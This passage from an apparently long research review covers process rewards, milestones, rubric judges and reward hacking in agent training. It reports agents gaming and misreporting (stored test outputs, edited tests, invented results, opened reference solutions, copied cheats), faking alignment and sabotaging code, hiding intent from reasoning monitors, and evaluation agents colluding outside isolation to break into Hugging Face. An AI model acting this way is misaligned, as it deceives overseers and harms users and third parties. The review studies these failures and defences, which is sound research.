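| Outcome reward (GRPO) | 12.2 | 29.0 | 4.2 |
| Sampled continuations (VinePPO) | 6.8 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| Step check | 28.4 | 80.6 | 32.6 |

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the methods used different amounts of computation and only the step-check method steered its runs towards a solution by playing the best of four moves. But a simpler version that neither steered its runs nor compared moves from the same position still solved 22.6% of Sokoban puzzles, so the step scores probably account for most of the gain.

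The checks also had to be accurate. When Yuan and colleagues swapped the scores of a random 20% of legal moves, the Sokoban result fell to 14.6%, close to the result with the outcome reward. With 40% swapped, it was 16.8%. The slightly better result at the higher error rate may be chance, since the reported spread covers repeated tests of one trained model, not repeated training.

A larger limitation is that each checker had a method for solving the puzzle built in. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) makes the same criticism of this line of work, saying that such checkers are specific to one task and depend on a controlled environment. For the more realistic customer-service tasks in τ²-bench, Yuan and colleagues used a stronger model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, as the reference. They rewarded the policy when its tool calls exactly matched the stronger model's. Qwen3-8B trained this way succeeded 46.4% of the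 time on held-out airline tasks, compared with 34.8% after GRPO, and 55.3% of the time on retail tasks, compared with 43.4%. The benefit barely carried over to telecom tasks, which were absent from training. The success rate there was 22.5%, compared with 20.2% for the untrained model, and the share of tasks solved in all three attempts fell from 7.0% to 4.4%.

### Rewarding milestones

It is often easier to recognize progress than to judge every action. Wang and colleagues reward *milestones*, changes in the environment that a program can detect, such as the agent picking up the right object. If the agent reaches a milestone at step $t_k$, every action since the previous milestone earns

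$$r_t = R \cdot \gamma^{\,t_k - t}$$

with $\gamma = 0.95$. When an agent reaches its first milestone on the fifth action, that action earns the full $R$ and the first action earns $0.95^4 R \approx 0.81R$. Actions after the last milestone reached earn nothing.

The training program then compares each action's reward with the average reward per action among runs that reached the same milestone. It adds this difference to the ordinary GRPO advantage, so the final result also counts. An agent that finds the right object and later drops it can still learn from having found it.

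On ALFWorld tasks that need more than seven actions, the small Qwen model reached 92.9% success with milestones, compared with 53.5% with GRPO and 79.5% with GiGPO, a method that compares actions whenever different runs pass through the same state. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, milestones raised success from 56.8% with GRPO to 75.6%. These gains are large, but seven or eight actions is a short run for current agents, and the program detected milestones using signals that the environments supplied.

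The method also assumes that once the agent has reached a milestone, it hardly matters how it got there. This is reasonable when the task is to find a mug, but not when the agent must respect a constraint along the way. If the milestone is "the old logs are gone", an agent that empties the directory has reached it, and the action that destroyed the settings file earns a reward. To prevent this, the milestone would also have to require that everything else is still there.

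When the environment provides no milestones, *MileGPO* (Qian, Wu and colleagues, 2026) infers them from states that recur in successful runs. It also infers "traps" from states that recur in failed runs, and gives more weight to states that predict the result reliably. This saves work, but the inferred milestones can be no better than the outcome check. If emptying the directory passes the check, the steps leading up to it will look like progress.

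### Estimating what a step is worth

The outcome check can also provide a score for an unfinished run. Yao and colleagues define the value of a run so far as the probability that the current policy will go on to pass:

$$V(h_t) = P(\text{pass} \mid h_t)$$

where $h_t$ is the record up to step $t$. To estimate it, the developer saves the state of the environment, lets the policy finish the task from there several times, and checks each result. Suppose that four of eight continuations pass before the agent selects its files, and only one of eight passes after it has selected them by creation date instead of last edit. The value has fallen from 0.5 to 0.125, so the selection step gets a score of −0.375.

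The method doesn't require people to label steps, and it works for any task with an outcome check. But running eight continuations from each point in a 100-step run would mean 800 partial runs, which Yao and colleagues consider impractical for long tasks. Using fewer continuations makes the estimates noisy. With three continuations and a true value of 0.5, the typical error is about 0.29.

VinePPO, the weakest trained method in the puzzle experiment, used three continuations per estimate. The untrained model solved no Sudoku puzzles, so nearly every continuation would have failed and nearly every estimate would have been zero. This can't fully explain VinePPO's weak result, because GRPO started from the same model and reached 29%.

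Yao and colleagues predict the final reward instead of sampling it. Before training, a stronger model compares earlier attempts at a coding task whose test results are known and writes a weighted list of criteria, such as whether the agent located the relevant code or checked for new faults after an edit. During training, the software stops every run after a fixed number of turns, and a judge model scores the unfinished run against the list. The policy learns from the difference between each score and the group's average, and the tests are not run again.

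After training on part of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, Qwen 3.5 9B solved 51.6% of the rest. It solved 49.7% after training on complete runs with test results, and the first method used 52.7% fewer training tokens. The difference in accuracy is small, but the reduction in tokens is substantial. The scores agreed with the tests on which of two runs was better only about 60% to 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This weak signal was evidently enough here, though the tests had already shaped the criteria.

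### Models that rate reasoning steps

A *process reward model* is a language model that rates each step of a solution. Early work concentrated on mathematics. *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (Uesato et al., 2022) found that feedback on final answers produced about as many correct answers as feedback on steps, but that correct reasoning required step feedback or a model that imitated it. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) introduced PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 human judgments of individual steps. A model trained on such judgments was better at picking out correct solutions than one trained on final answers.

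Human labels are expensive, as *Hybrid Reward Normalization for Process-supervised Non-verifiable Agentic Tasks* (2025) notes, so other developers train these models on sampled continuations. The trained model takes the question and the solution up to step $i$ and gives that step a score $r_i$. Developers then have to turn the scores into one reward. Skywork uses the last score because its model estimates the chance of eventual success, while Qwen uses the lowest because its model is meant to detect the first error. Scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.7 would therefore give a reward of 0.7 under Skywork's rule and 0.2 under Qwen's.

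*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) examined what these models respond to. Rewording a solution barely changed its score, which is what should happen. But inserting a false assumption lowered Skywork's score by only 0.15 on average, compared with 0.78 for Qwen's. Removing the question lowered Skywork's score by 0.20 and Qwen's by 0.07. A model whose score hardly changes without the question can't be doing much to check whether the solution answers it.

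Tiwari and colleagues then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, rewarding it only with the process reward model's scores. With the Skywork model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3–4%. When they reworded the trained policy's solutions to the following year's problems, the average score dropped from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained policy had scored 0.246, so 43% of the gain came from style. The other 57% remained after rewording, but accuracy was so low that little of it can have come from better mathematics.

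The policy trained with rewards from the Qwen model ended up writing only one sentence, which said it would solve the problem step by step. That sentence contains no error, so it received a perfect reward, and accuracy fell to zero. The same model had resisted a direct attack, in which a program searched for strings of tokens that raise the score of a wrong solution. That attack had raised the small Skywork model's average score from 0.305 to 0.924 on problems not used in the search.

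Such a weak policy could rarely earn a reward on AIME problems by solving them, which probably made exploitation more likely. But in *VeriGate* (2026), Gupta and Joshi report a similar failure on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, where accuracy fell from 71.11% to 31.16% when a process reward model supplied the reward. In their remedy, the training program uses the outcome check whenever attempts in a group differ in their results, and step scores only when every attempt has failed. This restricts step scores to groups from which GRPO would otherwise learn nothing, and they report that it avoided the exploitation.

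### Checking a plan before anything happens

Step checks can also help an agent after its training ends. Yao and colleagues used scores from such checks to decide which of eight unfinished runs by the model Nemotron 3 Ultra to continue. Their method solved 67.6% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with 58.6% for random selection. A perfect choice among complete runs would have solved 76.2%.

A check can also run before the agent has changed anything. In *Spec Kit Agents* (2026), Taghavi and Bhavani have a coding agent write a specification, a plan and a task list, in that order, before it writes code. After each document, a validator compares it with the project to check, for instance, that the files named in the plan exist, the required libraries are present and the tasks are in a workable order. A read-only search before each stage gives the agent relevant facts about the project.

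One experiment tested added searches and checks on 32 features in five software projects. A model judge rated the results 3.66 out of 5 with the searches and checks, and 3.51 without them. The checks alone reached 3.57. Average completion time rose from 24 to 37 minutes. In a blinded comparison of six pairs of results, people preferred the version without the additions in 19 votes and the version with them in 8, with 33 ties. Six pairs are too few to settle the matter, but the votes don't support the judge's ratings. The software also approved every plan automatically, so the experiment couldn't show what a human reviewer would have caught.

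Checking a plan is more valuable when mistakes are irreversible. In the log-file task, the agent could list the files it intends to delete, and a script could compare their dates with the 30-day limit. An outcome check would catch a wrongly chosen file only after the agent had deleted it.

### Would step approval make agents safer?

Lightman and colleagues argued that outcome supervision can reward a bad process that happens to reach a good result, whereas process supervision rewards reasoning that people endorse. Similarly, when an agent is trained with an outcome check, the check reinforces any sequence of actions that passes, including ones nobody has thought of. If a reviewer has to approve each step, an action is rewarded only if the reviewer understands why it is sensible. The reviewer would reject a step such as changing the date on a log file, even if it improved the final score.

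For checking intermediate steps to work, a step must not be rewarded for what later steps achieve. Yuan and colleagues score each step on its own, so a step that only prepares an exploit gains nothing when the exploit succeeds. Estimating a step's value from sampled continuations does give it credit for later success. If changing the dates makes a run more likely to pass, the estimated value rises and training reinforces the change.

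Process reward models can be exploited, which is a serious problem for the argument. People can't review every step of thousands of training runs, so a model has to do it. Tiwari and colleagues used two such models as rewards. Qwen's gave top marks to a sentence with no content, and Skywork's gave high scores to elaborate but flawed solutions. Human judgments contain errors too. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K are wrong. Yuan and colleagues' checkers avoid one weakness by scoring only the move and not the reasoning around it, but even a reliable check on single actions can miss a harmful combination. A reviewer might approve opening a customer's file and later approve sending an email, without noticing that the email contains the file.

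Step approval can also block good methods that nobody foresaw. An agent might add the same suffix to the names of the old logs, confirm that there are twelve, and then delete every file with that suffix. This is arguably more careful than deleting the logs straight away, but a checker that compares commands with a reference would give the renaming no credit. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their expert model's list of acceptable actions may be incomplete. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a model trained to copy ready-made solutions succeeded on 43% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 91.4% for one trained with milestones. Copying differs from reinforcement learning in other ways too, but the gap suggests that restricting an agent to known solutions can lower its success rate.

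Milestones let the agent find a better route, but they also let it take a harmful one. A compromise would be to use step checks only to penalize actions that break a constraint, and to reward progress only through the outcome check. In the log-file task, any command that would alter a file other than the twelve old logs would fail the step check, but the agent could delete those twelve however it liked. The developer would still need to know which changes to forbid, but would not need to anticipate every good method.

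## What happens when an agent satisfies the check but not the task?

When agents hack their reward, they often take steps that the developer didn't think to forbid. In tests from 2026, the share of runs in which agents did this ranged from zero to nearly all, depending on the model, the task and the instructions.

### Why stronger policies find more gaps

Training can reinforce a shortcut only if it appears among the attempts, and a stronger policy may try it more often. Suppose once in 1,000 attempts at the log-file task, the policy changes the dates on the old logs instead of deleting them. A group of eight attempts has a 0.8% chance of including this shortcut. If a more capable policy tries it once in 50 attempts, the chance rises to 15%.

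In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team trained a coding model against software tests. The model's pass rate stayed high, but the share of runs that passed without a known shortcut fell sharply late in training.

Selection can favour shortcuts even without training. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had coding agents write large programs over many rounds, guided by tests that the agents could see. On one task, an agent had to build a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. It produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of a hidden set. The search program instead chose a version that contained only a table of stored outputs for the visible tests, which passed 97% of those tests and none of the hidden ones.

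Agents also tend to take shortcuts more often when tasks are harder to complete honestly. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) made tasks harder without changing the available shortcuts. Successful honest runs then took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12, and all 13 models cheated more often. Developers tend to give better agents harder work, so improving an agent may not reduce how often it faces tasks where cheating is easier than honest work.

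But greater general ability can narrow the gap between passing the check and doing the task. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, more capable models did better on the hidden tests because they were better at building working software. A stronger policy is more dangerous mainly when it got stronger by optimizing against a faulty check, or when it can find a shortcut but still can't do the task.

### What the shortcuts look like

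An agent can pass the check without doing the task by reading an answer left where it can find it, altering the test, or fitting its work to the tests it can see. In the log-file task, the agent could copy the count from the checker's records, edit the checking script, or always report twelve because the visible test directory holds twelve old logs.

The Qwen Team reviewed training runs in which its model Qwen-Turbo repaired bugs in real software. The model fitted its code to visible tests in 30% of runs, searched the project's history in 21%, and tampered with the tests' expected results in 4%. Runs with these behaviours passed less often than the average of 60%. The shortcuts were probably less useful because the team had already removed later fixes from the histories and disabled network access where tasks didn't need it. Agents may also take shortcuts mainly when they are stuck. Despite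 these precautions, the model retrieved an existing solution in 4.3% of runs, and 72% of those runs passed.

Models often describe such behaviour as ordinary problem-solving. Thaman found an explicit justification in 72% of the exploits for which written reasoning was available. In one run, an agent had to train a prediction model and report its accuracy. The agent read the checking script, saw that it didn't test the model, and made up the results. In its reasoning, the agent described this as prioritizing a valid submission because time was short.

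### How often agents cheat

Thaman's benchmark has four task families, data processing, log analysis, code optimization and file reconstruction, each with six steps. A grader outside the agent's environment recomputes the right answer, and a separate program searches the record of each run for signs of cheating. A manual review confirmed cheating in 47 of 50 flagged runs and found none in 50 unflagged runs.

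The table gives the percentage of cheating for seven of the 13 models:

| Model | Standard tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6 | 9.7 |
| o3 | 11.8 | 19.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9 | 22.3 |

DeepSeek trained V3 and R1-Zero from the same base model, V3 mainly on example answers and R1-Zero with reinforcement learning. Their cheating rates, 0.6% for V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, suggest that reinforcement learning encourages cheating. But other parts of their training also differed, and this is only one pair of models.

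The small percentages need caution because they don't fit the described sample size. Thaman describes ten instances of each family, which would give 60 scored steps, so the lowest possible rate above zero would be 1.7%. Yet the paper reports rates as low as 0.4% for a family. The large differences between models are more informative than the exact figures, though even the newest of these models is about a year old.

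*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of models before and after reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to work through problems at length. The paper used eight settings, five of them unrelated to coding. In one, the agent has to summarize an article, but the file is empty. The agent can see that the scoring program only checks the format of the answer, so it can pass by inventing a summary. In another, the agent can reach a sales quota only by recording an invalid sale.

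In every pair of models, the cheating rate rose after reasoning training, by 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Part of the increase could reflect skill, because some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to cheat. The smallest increase came from a pair in which the earlier model had already learned from the written reasoning of other reasoning models. Giving a model more time to reason had a weaker effect. All six models tested cheated more at the high reasoning setting than at the low one, but the error bars overlapped for three of them.

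*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) tested newer agents by adding a folder with the reference solution and tests to 89 command-line tasks. Software recorded whenever an agent opened those files, so nobody had to judge the agent's intentions from its reasoning. When given no warning, the five agents opened the files in 23% to 48% of runs.

Not all of this was clearly misconduct. The note in the folder, as printed in the paper, explained what the files were for but didn't forbid reading them. In one run, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the reference solution and offered to redo the task without it. But the software detected only the planted shortcuts, so agents may have used others unnoticed.

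These rates are a poor guide to how the same models behave in other settings. Roth and colleagues ran four of the five on ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, and the models cheated on 78% to 100% of them. On EvilGenie, another test of cheating by coding agents, they cheated at most 2% of the time. Of the four, GLM-5.2 cheated most often with the planted folder and least often on ImpossibleBench.

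*SpecBench* uses a different measure, the share of visible tests passed minus the share of hidden tests passed. Its 30 tasks range from a data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests check each feature separately, and the hidden tests check that the features work together, as the specification requires. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, a gap of 65 points.

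Larger programs had larger gaps. At the 90th percentile, the gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but they found that deliberate exploits were rare and that most failures came from features that worked alone and broke when combined. An agent that tries to build a database and fails isn't exploiting the check in the same way as one that stores the answers, but either way the user gets a good test report for software that doesn't work.

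Adding combined tests to the visible set reduced the database gap from 35 to 9 points on average, but the compiler gap grew by 25 points. Better test coverage helps when an agent is able to build the right thing but lacks the feedback to do so, and it can't make up for missing ability.

### What reduces cheating, and how much remains

Before training, the Qwen Team used an AI judge to remove tasks whose instructions were unclear or whose tests didn't match the instructions. The judge explores the software project and reads the tests before deciding. Its best F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 95% for clarity and 81% for the match between tests and instructions. Training on the tasks it approved improved results on two of three software benchmarks and left the third about the same.

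The team's second measure was a monitor that reviews the whole run during training, including the commands, the files opened and any network access. It penalizes actions that match known shortcuts. Another agent regularly inspects new runs, and the team adds any recurring shortcut to the list. The averages over three software benchmarks were:

| Measure | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
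| Runs using a known shortcut | 37.76% | 1.31% |
| Passed using a known shortcut | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed without a known shortcut | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The last row is the sum of the two rows above it. The monitored model passed fewer tests in total, so a developer who looked only at the pass rate would have concluded that monitoring had made it worse. The introduction to *The Verification Horizon* credits both the judge and the monitor for the improvement, but this comparison tested only the monitor. The same monitor was also used to classify passes as clean. A shortcut missing from its list would have been neither penalized nor counted, so the true rate of cheating may be higher than 0.56%.

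Monitoring a model's reasoning carries an additional risk. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker et al., 2025) found that when such a monitor was part of the reward, strong training produced models that still cheated but no longer wrote down their intention to do so. The Qwen monitor checks actions, which are harder to disguise by rewording the reasoning.

Removing the opportunity to cheat is often simpler. Thaman protected the files used for grading, restricted which other files the agent could read, verified steps more strictly and randomized intermediate outputs. Average cheating fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success hardly changed (83.2% to 82.8%). No single measure cut cheating by more than 42%, so most of the benefit came from combining them. Many tasks still need protection. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) tested 1,860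 command-line tasks and found that agents instructed to cheat could pass 22% of them without solving them.

An agent may also cheat because the task gives it no acceptable way to fail. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told agents to skip or abandon work they couldn't do. When agents were asked to summarize a missing article, the share that invented a summary fell below 3% for every model except Grok 4, which still did so 7% of the time. The instruction worked less well on coding problems with a faulty test. Across all the impossible tasks, it greatly reduced cheating by OpenAI and xAI models, but other models cheated about as often as before or slightly more.

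Explicit bans had similarly uneven effects. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues named the exact shortcut to avoid, invalid sales almost disappeared, but cheating on the coding problems fell only modestly. Roth and colleagues tested warnings of increasing precision. The table shows the percentage of runs in which each agent opened the planted files:

| Agent's model | No warning | General warning | Warned of a leak | Told not to open solutions or tests | Told not to read the folder |
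|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7 | 11.8 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7 | 17.4 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5 | 15.9 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9 | 25.0 | 5.7 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7 | 59.8 | 52.3 | 7.0 | 16.3 |

The general warning is the most realistic, because a developer who knew about the folder could remove it. It roughly halved the cheating rate for four agents, but Gemini's rate went up. An exact ban left three agents at zero, although with fewer than 90 runs each, their true rates could still be around 3%. In one run, GLM-5.2 reasoned that the ban on reading the files might not cover running them. Among runs with the general warning that ended in cheating, half had their first violation in the first quarter of the run, so a monitor that can stop a run would have to act early.

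The same method produced similar results in text games. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) found in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* that an explicit ban reduced cheating but didn't end it, while threats and promises made little difference. They call cheating "addictive" because agents that cheated once in a series of games almost always cheated again. But these agents remembered their earlier games, and already knowing where to find the answer could explain much of the repetition.

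### Does cheating spread to other misconduct?

An agent that learns to cheat on programming tasks might also learn to deceive people or sabotage their work. Anthropic researchers MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues tested this in a November 2025 paper, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on programming tasks from Anthropic's production training. The model learned to cheat. It also pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious actors, and attempted sabotage when it worked as a coding agent, including in the code for the paper itself, although the training had not targeted any of these behaviors.

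Safety training on ordinary chat prompts made the model behave well in chat, but its misconduct persisted in agent tasks. Developers who judge an agent by how it answers questions could miss this. The researchers built the setting to study this effect, choosing the tasks and first teaching the model about shortcuts. The experiment shows that cheating can spread in this way, but not how often it does in normal training.

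Three remedies worked: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that the shortcut was allowed. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) describes the last technique. Developers ask for the unwanted behaviour in the training prompts, for example by telling the model to write code that works only on the tests, and leave the request out when they use the model. In the Anthropic experiment, telling the model that the shortcut was allowed reduced misalignment by 75% to 90%, even though the model cheated more than 99% of the time.

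One explanation is that training changes how the model interprets its own behaviour, since cheating resembles other kinds of dishonesty when it breaks instructions but not when it is permitted. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested whether a developer could teach this interpretation in advance by training a model on synthetic documents saying that reward hacking was compatible with good behaviour. The model came to express that belief, defended it in debate and judged its own cheating more favourably, but learning to cheat still made it more misaligned. Models whose training prompts permitted cheating had levels of misalignment close to those of models that had never learned to cheat.

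It is therefore not enough for a model to be able to state and defend a belief. A training prompt that asks for the shortcut may work because it gives the model an immediate reason to cheat, so training does less to change how the model behaves when nobody has asked for a shortcut. Wichers and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since models trained with the request learned the behaviour less. However, the prompt doesn't fix the check, so training still rewards work that fails the task.

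### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers on 20 July. In a technical report in August, OpenAI traced the attack to a large group of these agents. An independent investigation published that month by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

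The task contributed to the Hugging Face hack by making intrusion part of the work. An agent in a cybersecurity evaluation has the tools and a reason to break into systems, so the target may be the only difference between doing the task and committing a real attack. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, nevertheless titled its analysis *The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face weren't just following instructions*.

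METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Locking away the answer key would not have removed that incentive. Hiding tests prevents an agent from fitting its work to them, but it also makes information about the scorer more valuable. In Thaman's benchmark, cheating rose sharply when chains of tasks first included a step that the agent couldn't check itself. Hiding the scorer is still sensible, but it increases the need for isolation that works even when an agent looks for a way out.

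### Copying a colleague's accepted shortcut

Agents that work together can also learn shortcuts from one another without any training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), a November preprint, reports 17 experiments on this. Nearly all used programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so a correct solution always failed. The instructions prohibited writing code for specific tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. In the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, which usually showed whether the code had passed the automatic check.

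The main results for one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, come from several separate experiments:

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat and a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat and a colleague's warning | 82% |
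| An unlabelled cheat and the same warning | 20% |

Vaid argues that agents treat the system's acceptance of code as permission to cheat. When agents working alone read one sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated without seeing another agent do it. In a team with an empty record and no such sentence, 4 of 68 cheated. But a colleague's cheat also shows an agent a method that works. In the first experiment, showing lone agents an anonymous piece of cheating code raised the number that cheated from 4 to 12 out of 60, and adding that the system had accepted it from a teammate made no difference. Permission and method probably both matter, which would explain why so many agents copied a cheat even after an audit had reversed its acceptance.

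The 94% figure is not a forecast for ordinary teams. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every problem had a faulty test, so honest agents could never get their work accepted. About 80% of the agents used the same model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the accepted cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

That doesn't show that Claude models generally resist copying. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues trained agents to cheat and gave the agents' code to 14 other models as a reference. According to Vaid, Claude Opus 4.7 copied the cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Hu and colleagues also found that cheats spread more easily when they looked like useful testing code than when they seemed unrelated to the task. A reviewer looking only for suspicious code could therefore miss the cheats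 most likely to spread.

Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure warnings reach colleagues before then. Clearing the shared record might help too, though Vaid didn't test this. Within the same conversation, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents whose first problem had an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

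## What can serve as feedback where no exact check exists?

A script can count deleted files, but it can't check whether a web page is pleasant to use, whether a report is sound, or whether a large program built from a loose brief is what the client wanted. Developers who train agents on such work must use a substitute, usually a model's judgment or people's reactions. These substitutes can improve agents, but most contain errors that an agent can learn to exploit.

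*The Verification Horizon* sets three demands on a training signal. It should be cheap enough to produce for every attempt, faithful to what the user wanted, and robust, meaning that it stays accurate while a policy is being optimized against it. The Qwen Team argue that most existing methods meet only two of these:

| Method | Cheap at scale | Faithful to intent | Robust under training |
|---|---|---|---|
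| Software tests | yes | only in part | fairly |
| Model as judge | yes | yes | no |
| Expert review | no | yes | yes |

This is a rule of thumb, since the Qwen Team did not measure the three qualities separately.

### Scoring against a rubric

A rubric divides quality into weighted criteria, and a judge model decides whether the work meets each one. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) writes the reward for a response $y$ to a request $x$ as

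$$R(x,y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k \, s_k(x,y)}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $s_k$ is 1 if the judge considers it met and 0 otherwise. Suppose the user in the log-file task also wants a short written account of the clean-up. The rubric might give 3 points for stating how many files the agent deleted, 1 for naming the directory and 1 for warning that the deletion is permanent. An account that lacks only the warning scores 4/5 = 0.8.

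The Qwen Team had a judge model score web pages from their source code and screenshots, using rubrics with an average of 25.9 items. Over 671 tasks, the judge ranked eight models in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.91. But it agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of head-to-head comparisons. Errors on single pages can cancel out in an average over hundreds, but training compares individual attempts, so the lower figure matters more there. When the team used judges of this kind as a reward, the policy learned to write ever longer styling and scripting code, which raised its score without making the pages better.

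### A bad judge and a bad rubric

A rubric reward can fail because the judge misapplies the criteria or because the criteria leave out something important. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates these two causes. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) with the same rubrics. At regular intervals, three more capable models graded the same answers. Whenever the training judge credited a criterion it had not credited at the previous interval, the researchers checked whether all three models rejected that credit.

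| Result | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| New credits rejected, medical | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21% throughout |
| New credits rejected, science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28% throughout |
| Fall in overall quality, medical (7-point scale) | 2.26 | 0.95 |
| Fall in overall quality, science (7-point scale) | 1.65 | 0.31 |

The judges often gave full credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion, only implied the required content, or discussed a related topic. In the log-file account, a judge might give full credit for the number of deleted files when the criterion also requires the directory's name. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistakes as the weak one, but only about a seventh as many. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the policy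 trained with the strong judge kept improving.

The last two rows of the table show that even the policies trained with the strong judge got worse in overall quality, which the three reference models assessed without a rubric. On medical questions, these models preferred the trained policy's answers 85.8% of the time when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers 78.4% of the time without it. Completeness had risen by 1.07 points, but conciseness had fallen by 2.91, relevance by 1.10 and factual correctness by 0.85.

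The content of the rubrics is a likely explanation. Criteria that reward an answer for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria that penalize errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. It is much easier to list what an answer should contain than every way it could mislead, so the policy could gain by adding material whether or not it was true. A strong judge gives less credit for padding, which may be why using one reduced the damage. However, Mahmoud and colleagues did not train on a corrected rubric, so their evidence for this explanation is a correlation. They also ran each training set-up only once and relied on models for the reference judgments.

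One proposed warning sign doesn't need a panel of expensive models. The policy writes answers given the rubric, and the developer measures how likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. This likelihood rises as the policy learns the criteria. In both runs with the weak judge, it stopped rising near the point where the panel's scores peaked, while the training judge's scores kept climbing. A developer can use this measure to decide when to stop training, but not to detect a bad rubric, because it only tracks how well the policy has learned the rubric it was given.

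Gupta and Joshi planted eight known biases in judges (*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Policies exploited six of them after 68 to 478 training steps and never exploited the other two. An auditing agent that did not see the judge flagged all six affected runs.

### Using the product

A judge that uses a web page can catch faults that are invisible in screenshots, such as a menu that doesn't open. The Qwen Team built one that works in three stages:

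1. A planning model reads the page and the rubric and writes a complete list of actions, such as clicks, key presses and form entries.
2. A program carries out the actions in a real browser and records what happens.
3. A judge model compares the recording and the source code with the rubric.

A judge that uses the page gives little credit for extra code unless the code changes how the page behaves. Training with this judge led to higher test scores than training with judges that didn't use the page, and the length of the code stayed stable. The judge also picked the best of four attempts as training examples for an unfinished version of Qwen3.7-Plus, whose score in a human evaluation rose from 78 to 84.

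The planner writes all its actions in advance, which saves computation and prevents an early mistake from disrupting later actions. But it can't investigate anything unexpected, such as an error message that appears after the third click. A policy might also learn to build pages that work only for the sequences of actions the planner usually writes. The Qwen Team acknowledge that automated judges still have trouble assessing qualities people notice immediately, such as whether an animation feels smooth.

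### Learning from users' reactions

Users often show whether the result was good, for instance by asking for the work to be undone. The Qwen Team collected 125,528 sessions in which senior engineers at their company worked with a coding assistant. A judge model labelled each user reply as positive, neutral or negative, quoted the words that supported the label, and recorded whether any complaint was fair. Excluding opening requests, 76.6% of replies were neutral, 20.0% negative and only 3.5% positive, because satisfied users usually move on to their next request.

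The team then trained a model on these sessions with a method called Span-KTO. It treats each of the assistant's responses that received a clear reaction as a span $S$, and calculates

$$r(S) = \sum_{t \in S} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t)}$$

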